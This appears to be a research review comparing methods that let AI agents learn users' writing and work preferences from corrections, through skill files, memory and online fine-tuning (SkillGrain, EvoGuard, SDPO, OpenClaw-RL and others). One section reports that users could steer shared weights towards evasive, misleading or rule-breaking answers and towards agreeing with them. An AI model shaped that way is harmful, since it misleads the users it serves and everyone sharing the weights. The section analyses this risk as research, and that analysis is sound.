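SkillGrain is a method for writing tasks. After a correction, the model reads the feedback together with the request, its own draft, the user's current skill and five of the user's earlier texts. It splits the feedback into separate rules and labels each one as transferable ("make the writing shorter") or not ("include Paris and the Louvre"). The program adds the transferable rules to the end of the user's skill and ignores the others. The result is closer to a memory note than to a skill in the Agent Skills format, because the model receives it with every request.

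Wang, Zhang and colleagues train the model to do this with GRPO. It writes four versions of each update, and a program scores them:

reward = v × (c + 2^(−n)) / 4

Here c is the number of preferences handled correctly, out of three (length, use of the first person, and one habit of expression such as exclamation marks), n is the number of one-off details stored, and v is 1 if the model correctly chose whether to change the skill and 0 otherwise. For the Paris message, storing only the wish for shorter text earns 1, storing Paris and the Louvre as well earns (3 + 0.25)/4, or about 0.81, and leaving the skill unchanged earns 0. With mixed feedback, missing a lasting wish therefore lowers the score far more than storing a detail that should have been dropped. A second training signal partly offsets this imbalance by rewarding or penalizing each "transferable" label separately from the wording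 of the rule.

The model then uses the best of the four skills to answer the same user's next request, and a separate reward trains it to write like that user.

### One correction, two meanings

Suppose a user asks for a summary of Monday's meeting, gets 400 words and replies, "Make this shorter and mention Anna's deadline."

If this user always prefers short texts, SkillGrain correctly stores "make the writing shorter" without mentioning Anna. The agent then keeps an unrelated email short on Tuesday without being told.

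But perhaps the user wanted a short summary only because they planned to send it as a text message. The feedback is word for word the same, and SkillGrain would probably store the same rule, since its prompt describes general writing preferences as transferable. When the user asks for a full project report on Tuesday, they get a thin one, so in this case the agent should have stored nothing.

The benchmark contains no style corrections that apply only once. A program compares each draft with the user's earlier texts and generates corrections where they differ, so a correction about length always moves the draft towards the user's usual length. The one-off corrections concern names, facts and terms. The results therefore show how well a model separates style from content, which is easier than working out whether a user wants a change just this once or every time.

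*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for coding agents that stores more about each correction: what the user wants, where it applies, under which conditions and with what exceptions. A correction might become a rule for one project only. If the system can't work out the meaning or the scope, the rule stays inactive. In the text-message example, it could store "keep it short in text messages" only if the user had mentioned the text message. Otherwise the system would have to wait for another correction, or the agent would have to ask.

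*MindMemOS* (2026) keeps corrections about the current task out of lasting memory, but may use them to find and remove one-off information that it stored earlier by mistake. For example, if the agent saved a rule on Monday to keep reports short, and the user answers Tuesday's short report with "no, this one should be long", the agent has a reason to doubt that rule.

### What SkillGrain learned

Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained three small models on 1,498 examples of forum posts, emails and Yelp reviews, then tested the models on 998 other examples, which added product reviews and scientific abstracts. The earlier texts mostly came from public collections of people's writing, but a language model wrote the new requests and another, Qwen3-4B, phrased the feedback. A program scored the results from 0 to 100 on the three preferences and on whether they wrongly included details from other requests.

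| Training and skill | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, no skill | 70.4 | 73.1 | 77.0 |
| No training, skill updated from feedback | 71.3 | 72.5 | 76.7 |
| No training, feedback split into rules | 69.4 | 70.9 | 77.2 |
| Trained to write, not to update the skill | 80.0 | 82.2 | 85.5 |
| Trained to write and to update the skill as a whole | 80.4 | 82.2 | 86.0 |
| SkillGrain | 82.0 | 84.0 | 87.3 |

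SkillGrain ranked first with all three models, but training the model only to write produced about five sixths of SkillGrain's gain over the untrained model without a skill. Learning to sort the feedback added about two points. The five earlier texts in the prompt show how long the user's texts are and how often they contain "I", so a trained model can pick up much of the style without any correction. The researchers didn't test a trained model that received no feedback, so we can't tell how much the corrections contributed.

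Skills written from feedback made almost no difference without training, and telling the model to split the feedback into rules didn't reliably help. A large current model might sort corrections well from the prompt alone, but the experiments covered only models with up to four billion parameters.

A single correction can be enough for a large improvement. In an email example that the researchers chose to illustrate the method, the score rose from 0.53 to 0.99 (out of 1) after the first update and was 0.89 on a further request. On average, most of the trained methods improved again after a second round of feedback, with SkillGrain still ahead. Each round is one interaction, so this is much faster than in MultiSessionCollab, where most of the improvement took place over five sessions. However, the simulated user named everything wrong with the draft, and the model already had samples of the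 user's writing.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested four preferences absent from training, including one for continuous prose without headings or lists. Qwen3-4B with SkillGrain followed the preference in 33 of 40 pairs of requests (82.5%), compared with 31 (77.5%) for the version trained to update the skill as a whole.

The sorting was fairly accurate. Of the rules the trained Qwen3-4B marked as transferable, 90% were correct for familiar kinds of text and 82% for new kinds. At the lower rate, about two of every ten stored rules would be mistakes, and SkillGrain has no step for removing them. It also can't replace rules. In one example, it stored "Make the text longer with additional useful details", and if that user later asks for shorter texts, the skill will contain both instructions.

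### Following the rule once it exists

Agents often don't follow preferences they have stored, so sorting corrections well is not enough. TellOnce therefore turns each rule into a check where possible. A program or a second model inspects what the agent is about to do or deliver, and can block an action or request a revision.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues first measured the problem using one real developer's coding sessions from about two months of daily use. From 142 cases in which an agent had gone against a correction, they built 19 tasks with 29 checks and ran them on six models. The agents followed 31.6% of the developer's preferences without any rules, 55.0% with all the rules as plain text, and 70.1% with scoped rules and checks. When shown only the relevant rules, they followed 54.0%, about the same as when shown all of them.

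Agents then learned from three simulated users and were tested on new tasks without further corrections. On ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna violated a preference in 83.1% of rounds with Mem0, 49.8% with the relevant TellOnce rules as text, and 34.7% with both the rules and the checks. The checks need extra computation, and the comparison didn't control for this.

### Why rewriting can make a skill worse

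Appending rules to a skill leaves its existing mistakes and contradictions in place. Letting the model rewrite the whole skill can fix them, but the model may also remove what made the skill useful.

In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models rewrite expert-written skills 30 times, without feedback or tasks to try them on. The average success rate on SkillsBench, a set of practical agent tasks, fell from 40.2% to 25.7%. About half of the drop came with the first rewrite.

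To find out what the rewrites had removed, they asked each model to write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the expert's version. Across their three benchmarks, content that appeared in all ten survived the 30 rewrites 84.2% of the time, compared with 23.1% for content that appeared in none. Restoring the lost content that the model never wrote by itself recovered 8.8 points on SkillsBench, twice as much as restoring the rest of the lost content.

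The experiment didn't include personal preferences, but if the same pattern holds for them, repeated rewriting would remove the user's own rules first and keep the generic advice. A model asked for a skill on editing files will probably include "check your changes" without being told to, but it won't include "put backups in the folder called Old", because only this user wants that.

Feedback doesn't fully prevent skills from getting worse with repeated edits. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes three ways this happens. The model may keep adjusting a rule to fit the latest case, add correct but incidental details until the skill is bloated, or overwrite something useful.

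### EvoGuard: compare before replacing

*EvoGuard* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a single rewrite of a skill does harm. The agent attempted a task once, and a model then rewrote the skill for that type of task using the record of the attempt and whether it succeeded. Most tests used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating or cleaning an object. No users were involved, and the environment scored each attempt as a success or failure.

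Of 900 skill rewrites by a model trained to write them, 40.0% scored lower than the version they replaced. Of 1,137 rewrites by a model without this training, 42.2% did. Many of these drops were small, and each score came from a single run through 100 tasks, so chance could explain some of them. Among the untrained model's rewrites, 7.7% lost at least ten percentage points and 11.3% gained at least ten. On average, rewriting changed scores little, but an agent that adopts every rewrite will eventually replace a good skill with a much worse one.

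Testing every rewrite on 100 tasks would take far more computation than the task that prompted it. Wang, Bai and colleagues instead ran such tests once, in advance, on a large pool of skills. They then trained an adapter for Qwen3-4B on 24,000 pairs of skills whose scores differed by at least ten points. The resulting selector, EvoGuard, reads the old and new skills and picks one in 24 milliseconds. When the pair was a skill and its rewrite, it chose the better one 86.3% of the time.

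| Tasks | No skills | Every rewrite adopted | EvoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household) | 36.7% | 45.5% | 56.5% |
| ScienceWorld (school science) | 10.2% | 9.4% | 15.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.1% | 25.7% | 28.4% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.2% |

The ALFWorld figures are averages for two small models, and the WebShop figures are for Qwen3-4B. On ALFWorld, the selector more than doubled the benefit of having skills while accepting only about 43% of the rewrites. The gains in programming and shopping were small. Asking an untrained Qwen3-4B which skill was better raised ALFWorld success no more than adopting every rewrite did, so an agent can't rely on rereading its own edits to check them.

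EvoGuard would be hard to apply to one person's preferences. Its training needs hundreds of tasks with a clear measure of success, and a developer is unlikely to have even 100 scored examples of how a particular user likes their emails. The selector is also given only the two skills and a general description of the task type, so if a rewrite drops "no bullet points", it has no information that this user cares about that rule.

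### Pooling many users' experience: SkillClaw

*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from many users because one user provides little evidence. Each night, an agent groups the sessions by the skills they used, compares successes with failures, and may revise a skill or write a new one. The system runs the old and new versions on relevant tasks from that day, and a model compares the outcomes. If the new version does better, every user gets it the next morning.

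Ma and colleagues simulated eight users over six days, with Qwen3-Max as the agent and as the judge of new skills. Scores rose in all four reported categories of tasks:

| Category | Day 1 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.0% | 60.3% |
| Search and retrieval | 22.7% | 34.6% |
| Creative work | 11.6% | 21.8% |
| Safety | 24.0% | 32.0% |

Some of the improvement is probably noise. The search score rose from 30.0% to 34.6% after a night when the system only retested the existing skills, and the whole rise in the safety score also followed such a retest. The published scores track the best set of skills so far, so they could rise by luck but couldn't fall.

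The accepted skills contained practical fixes, such as checking that a file exists before opening it. These help everyone, including users who haven't run into the problem themselves. Ma and colleagues argue that one user rarely provides enough evidence to tell a general improvement from an "idiosyncratic fix". To learn personal preferences, though, the agent needs to learn what is idiosyncratic. If seven users like bullet points and one doesn't, a shared skill will either ignore that one user or impose their taste on the others. Pooling users' sessions also means uploading them, including prompts and tool-call results, to a central system.

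### Asking the user to confirm: EvoAgent

*EvoAgent* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for foreign-trade companies that can propose a new or revised skill after reviewing a session but can't save it without the user's approval. The user sees every file that would change before confirming or rejecting the proposal. The program blocks an update if the skill has changed since the proposal, and it keeps one previous version so that the user can undo a change.

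This review lets users check whether a proposed rule matches their preferences, which only they can judge. The user who wanted a short text message would see the proposed rule "make the writing shorter" and could reject it before it made Tuesday's report too short. A user can also notice that a revision has dropped the rule about backups, which EvoGuard's selector does not specifically protect.

Confirming each proposed change takes users effort. In MultiSessionCollab, users made about two corrections per session even with notes, so one proposal per correction would mean around 40 confirmations over 20 sessions. People may start to approve them without reading. Users also cannot easily judge whether a long procedure will work better than the old one, which SkillClaw's nightly tests are meant to check. And because EvoAgent keeps only one earlier version, a user who approves two bad changes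 in a row can no longer restore the good version.

No experiment shows how well this works in practice. Zhang and colleagues ran 55 software tests of the proposal mechanism, all of which passed, but didn't measure its effect on users or on the quality of the skills. They report that GPT-5.2 scored about 28% higher with an earlier version of EvoAgent than without it. In that comparison, GPT-5.2 judged its own answers, and the model without EvoAgent saw only the last message of each conversation. With GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model, EvoAgent lowered the scores by 13% and 15%.

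An agent could use both approaches, with shared skills for procedures such as opening files and a separate file of personal rules that changes only with the user's consent. Neither group tested this combination.

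## Updating the model from users' next messages: SDPO

With notes and skills, the agent has to write down a user's correction before using it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which skips that step and trains the model's weights directly on whatever the user writes next. SDPO needs neither a reward model nor several responses to the same request, so it suits live conversations better than the GRPO training in MetaClaw.

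### One answer, read twice

Suppose a user asks how to fix a slow internet connection, the agent answers with a list, and the user replies, "No bullet points, and keep it short." SDPO computes the probability of each token in that answer twice. The first time, the model sees only the conversation up to the request, as it did when it wrote the answer. The second time, the program adds the user's reply and tells the model to use this "future user message" as guidance. The model writes nothing new. Each token gets a score, its advantage:

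advantage = log [π(token | history, next message) / π(token | history)]

Here π is the probability that the model gives the token, taking into account the part of the answer that comes before it. With invented numbers, the scores might look like this:

| Token in the answer | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bullet character | 0.30 | 0.03 | −2.3 |
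| "router" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| End of the answer | 0.20 | 0.60 | +1.1 |

Given the user's reply, the bullet's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.03. The natural logarithm of that ratio, 0.1, is about −2.3. Training then makes the bullet less likely, and an early end more likely, when the model is given only the request. Each update moves the bullet's probability slightly towards 0.03, and after enough updates the model leaves out bullets without being asked.

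GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a complaint about bullets would also penalize the advice to restart the router. SDPO is more selective, but it doesn't always find the right token. *Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* (2026) examined this kind of training on programming tasks and found that the token whose probabilities differed most was the main cause of the failure in only 1.1% to 8.9% of cases. That token often had nothing to do with the program's logic. Formatting should be easier, because the user is objecting to the bullet character itself.

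Even then, the first bullet probably receives most of the penalty, since a second bullet is predictable once the list has begun. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* shows a similar effect with a puzzle example where the wrong final answer received no penalty because it followed from earlier mistakes.

SDPO has more difficulty teaching a model to add a missing step, such as backing up a file, than to stop doing something unwanted, such as using bullet points. If the agent edits a file without copying it first, SDPO can penalize the start of the edit, but the response contains no copy command to reinforce. Kleine Buening and colleagues score only the tokens that the model produced, so the model would have to make a backup by chance before training could favour it. They tested only written answers, not agents that use tools.

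### A teacher with the same weights

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, usually larger model, the teacher. In self-distillation, the same model is both student and teacher, but as the teacher it is also given extra information, in this case the user's reply. Training is on-policy if the student learns from text it wrote, and off-policy if the text came from elsewhere.

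Thinking Machines compares three training methods to ways of learning chess. Ordinary reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. Off-policy distillation is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is like having someone grade each of your own moves.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduced SDPO for tasks such as programming, with error messages in place of a user's reply. SDPO solved 48.8% of the programming problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and needed a quarter as many attempts to reach GRPO's final accuracy. The gains were larger for larger models, presumably because learning from feedback depends on interpreting it correctly. Results from small models may therefore understate SDPO's benefit for large ones.

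On-policy training should also cause less forgetting, because it trains the model on text it already tends to produce. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), a single model learned several skills one after another from demonstrations without getting worse at the earlier ones.

*Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Davion and Rui, 2026) reports less reassuring results from 27 training runs on Qwen2.5-7B. Most runs lowered accuracy on older tasks. The average loss was at most 3.0 points, but scores on an instruction-following test fell by up to 8.3. The model's drift depended more on the kind of extra text the teacher saw, such as feedback or a worked solution, than on who wrote it.

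### Unrelated replies and one-off requests

If the user responds to a draft email with "What is 27*4?", the question gives no information about the draft. The two probabilities of each token are then almost the same, so the logarithm of their ratio is close to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues found this pattern in their examples of unrelated replies, so the training needs no separate step to sort feedback from new requests. When users changed the subject, some tokens received slightly positive scores, so moving on can count as weak approval.

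One-off requests are a bigger problem because they do concern the answer. In another of their examples, the user asks for a draft email in a formal, professional tone, and words such as "Hey" and "Quick" get strongly negative scores. Kleine Buening and colleagues expect the model to write more formal work emails from then on. That is right if the user always wants formal emails, but not if only this one needed to be formal, for example because it was going to a bank. Unlike TellOnce, SDPO has no field for the scope of a correction. OpenClaw-RL extracts a short hint from the user's message before training on it.

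*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits each message into parts before training. In data from real users, with Qwen3-8B, about 19% of the parts were corrections that any good answer would need, about 43% were refinements that suit only certain situations, and about 38% offered nothing reliable to learn. Only the corrections change the model's default behaviour, while a second adapter determines when a refinement applies.

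After training on simulated feedback, Li and colleagues' version of Qwen3-8B scored 55.9 on new tasks, compared with 49.6 for SDPO and 49.2 for the untrained model. With Ministral3-14B, SDPO scored slightly below the untrained model. These tests ran SDPO on stored conversations, where it may work less well than in live use. Li and colleagues' method also serves all users together, so although it would treat a dislike of bullet points as a refinement, it can't link that preference to a particular user.

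### The user's hidden reward

Alignment training usually aims to maximize a reward r, meaning how much the user values an answer. Nobody can observe this reward directly. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealized assumptions, SDPO maximizes it anyway. For a whole answer, averaged over the messages the user might send next:

log [π(answer | history, next message) / π(answer | history)] = r(history, answer) − log Z

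Z is a normalizing term. The result needs two assumptions. One is that the user is more likely to send a message the more reward it brings, with the probability rising exponentially. The other is that the model treats the message as a Bayesian would, as evidence about which answer came before it:

π(answer | history, message) ∝ π(answer | history) × p(message | history, answer)

Kleine Buening and colleagues call these assumptions "clearly idealized", and the second fits complaints particularly badly. Suppose half of all answers contain bullets, and the user complains about bullets after 80% of those answers and 5% of the others. By Bayes' rule, a complaint raises the probability that the answer had bullets from 50% to 94%. But SDPO requires the complaint to lower this probability. In practice it does, because the prompt presents the user's message as guidance for the answer rather than as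 evidence about it.

Another difficulty is that Z varies from answer to answer, so the answer with the highest advantage isn't necessarily the one the user values most. The theoretical result helps interpret SDPO, but the case for using the method depends on the experiments.

### Fifty interactions to a new style

Kleine Buening and colleagues ran three kinds of personalization test, all with simulated users:

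| Preference | Model trained | User and judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Over 85% wins after 50 interactions, over 95% after 200 |
| The opposite style after 250 interactions | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Quickly switched to the new style |
| Three compatible preferences, 500 interactions each | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Learned each one and kept the earlier ones |

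A win means that the judge preferred the trained model's answer to an earlier version's. In the first test, the earlier version was the untrained model. Each figure comes from 256 new prompts, and the judge saw every pair of answers in both orders. An answer that is still too long wins if the other one is longer, so a win rate of 95% doesn't mean that 95% of answers satisfied the user.

The model adapted quickly given how little training it received. The program updated the weights after every 16 interactions, so the first 50 interactions allowed about three updates. A user who has 13 interactions per session would reach 50 interactions in about four sessions and 200 in about fifteen.

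Real users would probably take much longer, because the simulated user commented on style after every answer and had instructions to comment on nothing else. Peng and colleagues found explicit feedback in 18% of interactions in real chats. At that rate, 50 comments would take about 280 interactions, or 21 sessions, and many of the comments would be about plain errors instead of style. Li and colleagues also compared feedback quality, using a model that judged the feedback fully usable in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users but only 50.4% of tasks with real ones.

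The trained model matched and sometimes outperformed an oracle, which was the same Qwen3-4B with the user's full profile in its prompt. But the profile is only a sentence or two long, and saving it as a note would give roughly the oracle's performance from the second session on. Training is more useful when the user can't describe the preference.

The reversed preference shows that SDPO can unlearn an earlier one. Training moves the same probabilities in the opposite direction, whereas a system that keeps notes can end up storing both the old preference and the new one. The user still has to complain about the old style until the model has had enough updates.

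In the third test, the user first disliked emojis, then also filler praise and closing pleasantries, and then also long lists and heavy formatting. The researchers compared the model with how it was when each preference was introduced, and the earlier preferences stayed strong. But all three preferences were for plainer text, so learning one may have helped preserve the others. Conflicting preferences, such as short chat replies but detailed reports, would be a harder test. At 13 interactions per session, the 1,500 interactions would take a real user about 115 sessions, or more than five months at one session per working day.

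### The same model as user and judge

In all of these tests, the same model played the user and chose the winner. If it misread the user's tastes, it could miss that mistake when judging, as in MultiSessionCollab. With SDPO, the misreading would also end up in the trained model's weights.

The judge was also told to ignore whether answers were correct, so a short summary could win even if it left out the main point or got it wrong. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the models' other abilities after general training but don't report such tests for the personalized models.

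They switched to Claude Haiku 4.5 for the third test because Qwen3-8B and even Qwen3-14B were too unreliable in both roles. The earlier tests used simpler prompts and preferences, but the models' unreliability is still a reason to treat the exact win rates from those tests with caution.

Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, repeated this kind of test with eight simulated users, three newer small models and 250 interactions per user. Win rates averaged over training were between 84.5% and 89.0%, so the basic finding holds up. DeepSeek-V4-Flash served as both simulated user and judge. On a subset of the tests, it gave SDPO a win rate of 77.1%, while two other judges gave 74.1% and 71.8%. Using one model for both roles seems to have raised SDPO's win rate by a few points at most, although all three judges were language models.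 Performance fell in later interactions as the conversation history grew.

Hwang and colleagues then combined training with notes. Their model writes hypotheses about the user, rates its confidence in each from 1 to 5, and revises them as evidence comes in. Both the student and the teacher receive the hypotheses during training. With Qwen3.5-4B, this raised the average win rate from 84.5% to 88.9%.

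One of their tests needed no judge, because the model had to predict which of several flights a user would choose from that user's earlier choices:

| Method | Correct predictions, range over three models |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 40–42% |
| Written hypotheses only | 42–48% |
| Self-distillation only | 62–74% |
| Both | 62–76% |

Training produced nearly all of the improvement here, and the notes added little. But the model appears to have been trained on all 624 users together, so it probably learned how to interpret choices in general rather than any one traveller's tastes.

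Model judges can also miss real improvements. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) gave a judge pairs of answers in which only one had fixed what a real user complained about. The judge picked the fixed answer in 34% to 54% of cases. The true figure is uncertain because another model had labeled which answers were fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators on real conversations (a kappa of 0.24). The judges in the SDPO tests could see the user's preferences, which should make them better at noticing when an answer follows one.

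### Training on 14,000 real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues also used SDPO to improve models for all users. They trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations containing about 50,000 interactions. The conversations came from a collection selected for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for changes. Older GPT models had written the answers, so this training was off-policy.

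Qwen3-8B improved on all five main benchmark scores, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and programming questions. When the researchers replaced the selected conversations with a random sample, Qwen3-8B lost 0.6 points on the same questions but still gained 1.4 on AlpacaEval. Changes this small could be due to chance.

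To check that the models weren't simply copying the old answers, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on those answers in the ordinary way, and its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. SDPO can learn from a bad answer because it uses the user's complaint to lower the probability of the tokens that prompted the complaint.

Liu and colleagues had earlier found that training on what real users said in their feedback helped on short questions written by people but not on longer, more complex ones.

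### Users who steer the weights

Because SDPO learns from whatever the user writes, a user can deliberately train the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that a user could move the model towards unsafe behaviour by rewarding evasive, misleading or rule-breaking answers over many conversations. SDPO ignores irrelevant messages, but it doesn't distinguish harmful preferences from harmless ones. It may also strengthen a model's tendency to agree with its user.

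The danger is greater if many people share the trained weights. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user's feedback can lastingly change a model for everyone. Separate weights for each user would confine most of the damage to that user, though an agent with access to email or shared files could still harm other people.

As a safeguard, Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the user's next message. The teacher would then interpret the message in light of those principles, so a request to hide risks, for example, might no longer make a misleading sentence more probable. They didn't test this safeguard, which would depend on the model applying the principles correctly to every message, including those from users trying to get around them.

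## Online fine-tuning compared with memory: OpenClaw-RL

Kleine Buening and colleagues compared SDPO with an oracle, but not with an agent that has to write its own notes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, compared online training with memory directly. They counted the sessions an agent needed to satisfy each of three simulated users when it trained its weights on their reactions and when it used one of two memory systems. Training took over four fewer sessions when the three users shared one model, and a tenth of a session fewer when each user had a separate model.

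### A score for each reaction and a hint for some

The model runs on a server, and the user's agent program (OpenClaw in these tests) sends its requests there. Each new request includes the user message or tool output that followed the agent's previous response, so the server can match each response with the reaction to it. The server trains only on the agent's main responses, not on side requests such as those for organizing memory.

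A process reward model acts as the judge. It reads each response together with the user's reaction and scores the response +1, −1 or 0. It can score a response several times and take the majority vote. It is instructed to give −1 whenever the user asks for a change. The first time a user writes "no bullet points, please", the request therefore lowers the response's score, and OpenClaw-RL learns from a message that *The Verification Horizon* would have labelled neutral.

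Under the same instructions, moving on counts as approval, so a user who dislikes a format but carries on with the work trains the agent to use it again. A successful tool call also scores +1, even though it usually reveals nothing about the user's preferences.

If the reaction shows how the response could have been better, the judge also writes a hint of one to three sentences, such as "Use a warmer tone and mention what the pupil did well." A message like "thanks, looks good" produces a score but no hint.

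Training starts whenever the server has collected 16 new samples. Serving, judging and training run as separate processes, and the serving process receives new weights between requests, so users don't have to wait. MetaClaw, by contrast, postpones training until the user is away.

### One loss for scores and hints

The training combines both signals in one loss, the quantity that each update tries to reduce:

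loss = w₁ × score loss + w₂ × hint loss

The two weights are equal by default. Scores are available for almost every response, but each is a single number for the whole text. Hints are rarer but show which tokens to change. Wang and colleagues combine them so that the model learns something from most responses and more from those a user corrected.

The score loss comes from GRPO, which compares a group of responses, but a live user provides no such group. The first version of the paper uses the score as the advantage instead, so a score of +1 raises the probability of every token in the response and a score of −1 lowers it.

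The hint loss uses self-distillation, as SDPO does, but with the hint in place of the user's full message. SDPO scores only the tokens that the model wrote, whereas the revised OpenClaw-RL scores the K most likely tokens at each position. For each such token v:

advantage = p(v) × clip(log [π(v | history, hint) / π(v | history)], −1, +1)

Here p(v) is the token's share of the total probability of the K candidates, without the hint. Suppose an agent started to edit a file without backing it up. If the start of a copy command was among the K candidates, training can make it more likely, which SDPO can't do. Training still doesn't cover the rest of the command because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the loss includes only the next token after the text the agent actually wrote, not how the response would have continued after a different choice.

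If the judge has written several hints, the program has to choose one. It lists the K likeliest tokens with and without each hint, counts how many appear on both lists, and adds up the counts over the whole response. The hint with the highest total wins. Take an invented example with K = 4 at the start of a homework answer:

| Prompt | Four likeliest first tokens | Shared with the prompt without a hint |
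|---|---|---|
| No hint | The, Sara, To, bold marker | – |
| "Write plain sentences without bold type" | The, Sara, To, So | 3 |
| "Sound like a tired teenager" | ok, so, idk, Sara | 1 |

The program would choose the hint about bold type. The other hint would lead the model to write a completely different answer, so its probabilities would be little help in improving the existing one. Wang and colleagues found that such mismatches make training unstable. One weakness of the rule is that a hint that changes nothing would have perfect overlap. The rule favours mild hints and relies on the judge to leave out empty ones.

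The clip limits how much a single token can affect the update. The bullet in the earlier SDPO example had a log ratio of −2.3, which OpenClaw-RL would clip to −1. In a test that rewarded the model for correct final results, responses grew steadily longer without the clip. By the end, half of them hit the length limit, compared with a fifth when the clip was used.

### A student, a teaching assistant and a teacher

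Language models played all three users, whose work involved GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The student wanted help with homework, the teaching assistant wanted detailed, specific comments on the student's work, and the teacher wanted friendly, patient comments. The agent ran on a four-billion-parameter model.

The simulated teacher knew nothing about the homework and could give only short, general instructions such as "make it friendlier". The teaching assistant's instructions were similar. Real users mix remarks about style with corrections of content, so their preferences would be harder for an agent to identify.

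It isn't clear exactly which preference the agent had to learn from the student, because the paper's accounts of the student conflict. The first version describes a student who doesn't want to be caught using AI, and in its examples the trained agent stops using bold type and obvious step-by-step formatting. The student instructions in the revised version are for someone who wants to learn the method and see every step, and who must not ask the agent to hide its help. These instructions also don't match the revised version's own description of the student.

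An agent passed the test for a user when its first reply was suitable in three consecutive sessions. The measure is a form of sessions to criterion, the number of sessions an agent needs to pass. Each user had at most 72 sessions, and the researchers averaged the results of five runs.

### The advantage of sharing a model

Wang and colleagues list sessions separately for each user and give no totals. The totals below are three times the averages.

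| Condition and measure | OpenClaw-RL | Mem0 | Cognee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared training, average sessions per user | 10.3 | 14.5 | 14.9 |
| Shared training, total for three users | 30.9 | 43.5 | 44.7 |
| Separate training, average sessions per user | 15.0 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| Separate training, total for three users | 45.0 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

In its list of contributions, the paper says that OpenClaw-RL learns more efficiently than memory and gives the figure of 10.3 sessions. That holds for three people who share a model, but the table shows no difference for one person whose agent learns only from their own sessions.

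The averages for separate training also obscure the fact that neither approach was better for every user. The student needed 19.2 sessions with OpenClaw-RL and 13.4 with memory. Based on the overall averages, the other two users averaged about 12.9 sessions with OpenClaw-RL and about 16 with memory.

Sharing a model helped because each user benefited from the others' sessions. If all three users worked at the same pace, the shared model had trained on about 31 sessions by the time it satisfied the average user, with only about ten from that user. A separately trained model needed 15 sessions from its user. The 20 or so sessions from other people therefore replaced fewer than five of the user's own, so each was about a quarter as useful as one of the user's own.

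Some of this benefit may come from more frequent updates. A homework session needs at least four agent responses: to read the file, show the text, save it and confirm. At that rate, one user takes about four sessions to supply the 16 samples for an update, while three users need little more than one session each.

The three tasks also have much in common. All the simulated users work with homework files, want to see the text before the agent saves it, and ask the agent to add it to the end of the file instead of overwriting what is there. The teaching assistant and the teacher both tend to want fuller comments. Learning these habits from one user therefore helps a model work with the others.

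Another experiment suggests that sharing depends on such similarities. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) tested CODuel, a method that learns from simulated users' choices and transfers what it learns between them. In most settings, transfer removed 28% to 34% of the excess regret, a measure of how much worse the agent does while it is learning. When the researchers scrambled the preferences separately for each user, so that one user's choices did not help predict another's, the effect was between −1% and +1%.

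### Three good replies in a row

An agent can also pass the test by luck. Suppose it never learns anything but produces a suitable first reply with probability p in every session. The expected number of sessions until it has three successes in a row, including those three, is

1/p + 1/p² + 1/p³

This comes to 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 sessions if p = 0.5, slightly fewer than either memory system needed, and about 244 if p = 0.17. A result of 15 sessions is therefore good evidence of learning only if the untrained agent was usually wrong, which it probably was, at least for the student. In the first version, the untrained model's answers to the student scored 0.17 on average and the best trained model's scored 0.81, though these were quality ratings, not success rates.

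Luck also makes the results noisy. For the agent that is right half the time, the standard deviation is about 12 sessions, so an average over three users and five runs would have a standard error of about three sessions. Agents that improve steadily should vary less, so the advantage of four to five sessions with shared training may well be real. The student's result with separate training is less certain because it comes from only five runs per method. The gap of 0.1 sessions between the averages with separate training is too small to distinguish from chance.

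An agent can also pass without having fully learned the preference. One that is right only 80% of the time passes after fewer than five sessions on average.

### Is Cognee a skill-evolution method?

Wang and colleagues write that OpenClaw-RL outperforms "memory and skill-evolution methods". Mem0 is a memory system, so "skill-evolution" presumably refers to Cognee, though its developer, also called Cognee, describes it as a memory platform. Cognee turns documents and conversations into a knowledge graph, a network of items and the relations between them, which agents can search.

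For Cognee, the OpenClaw-RL paper cites *Optimizing the Interface Between Knowledge Graphs and LLMs for Complex Reasoning*, in which Markovic, Obradovic and colleagues (2025) tuned the settings for building and searching this graph. They aimed to answer questions that require several connected facts, a task that does not involve revising a skill.

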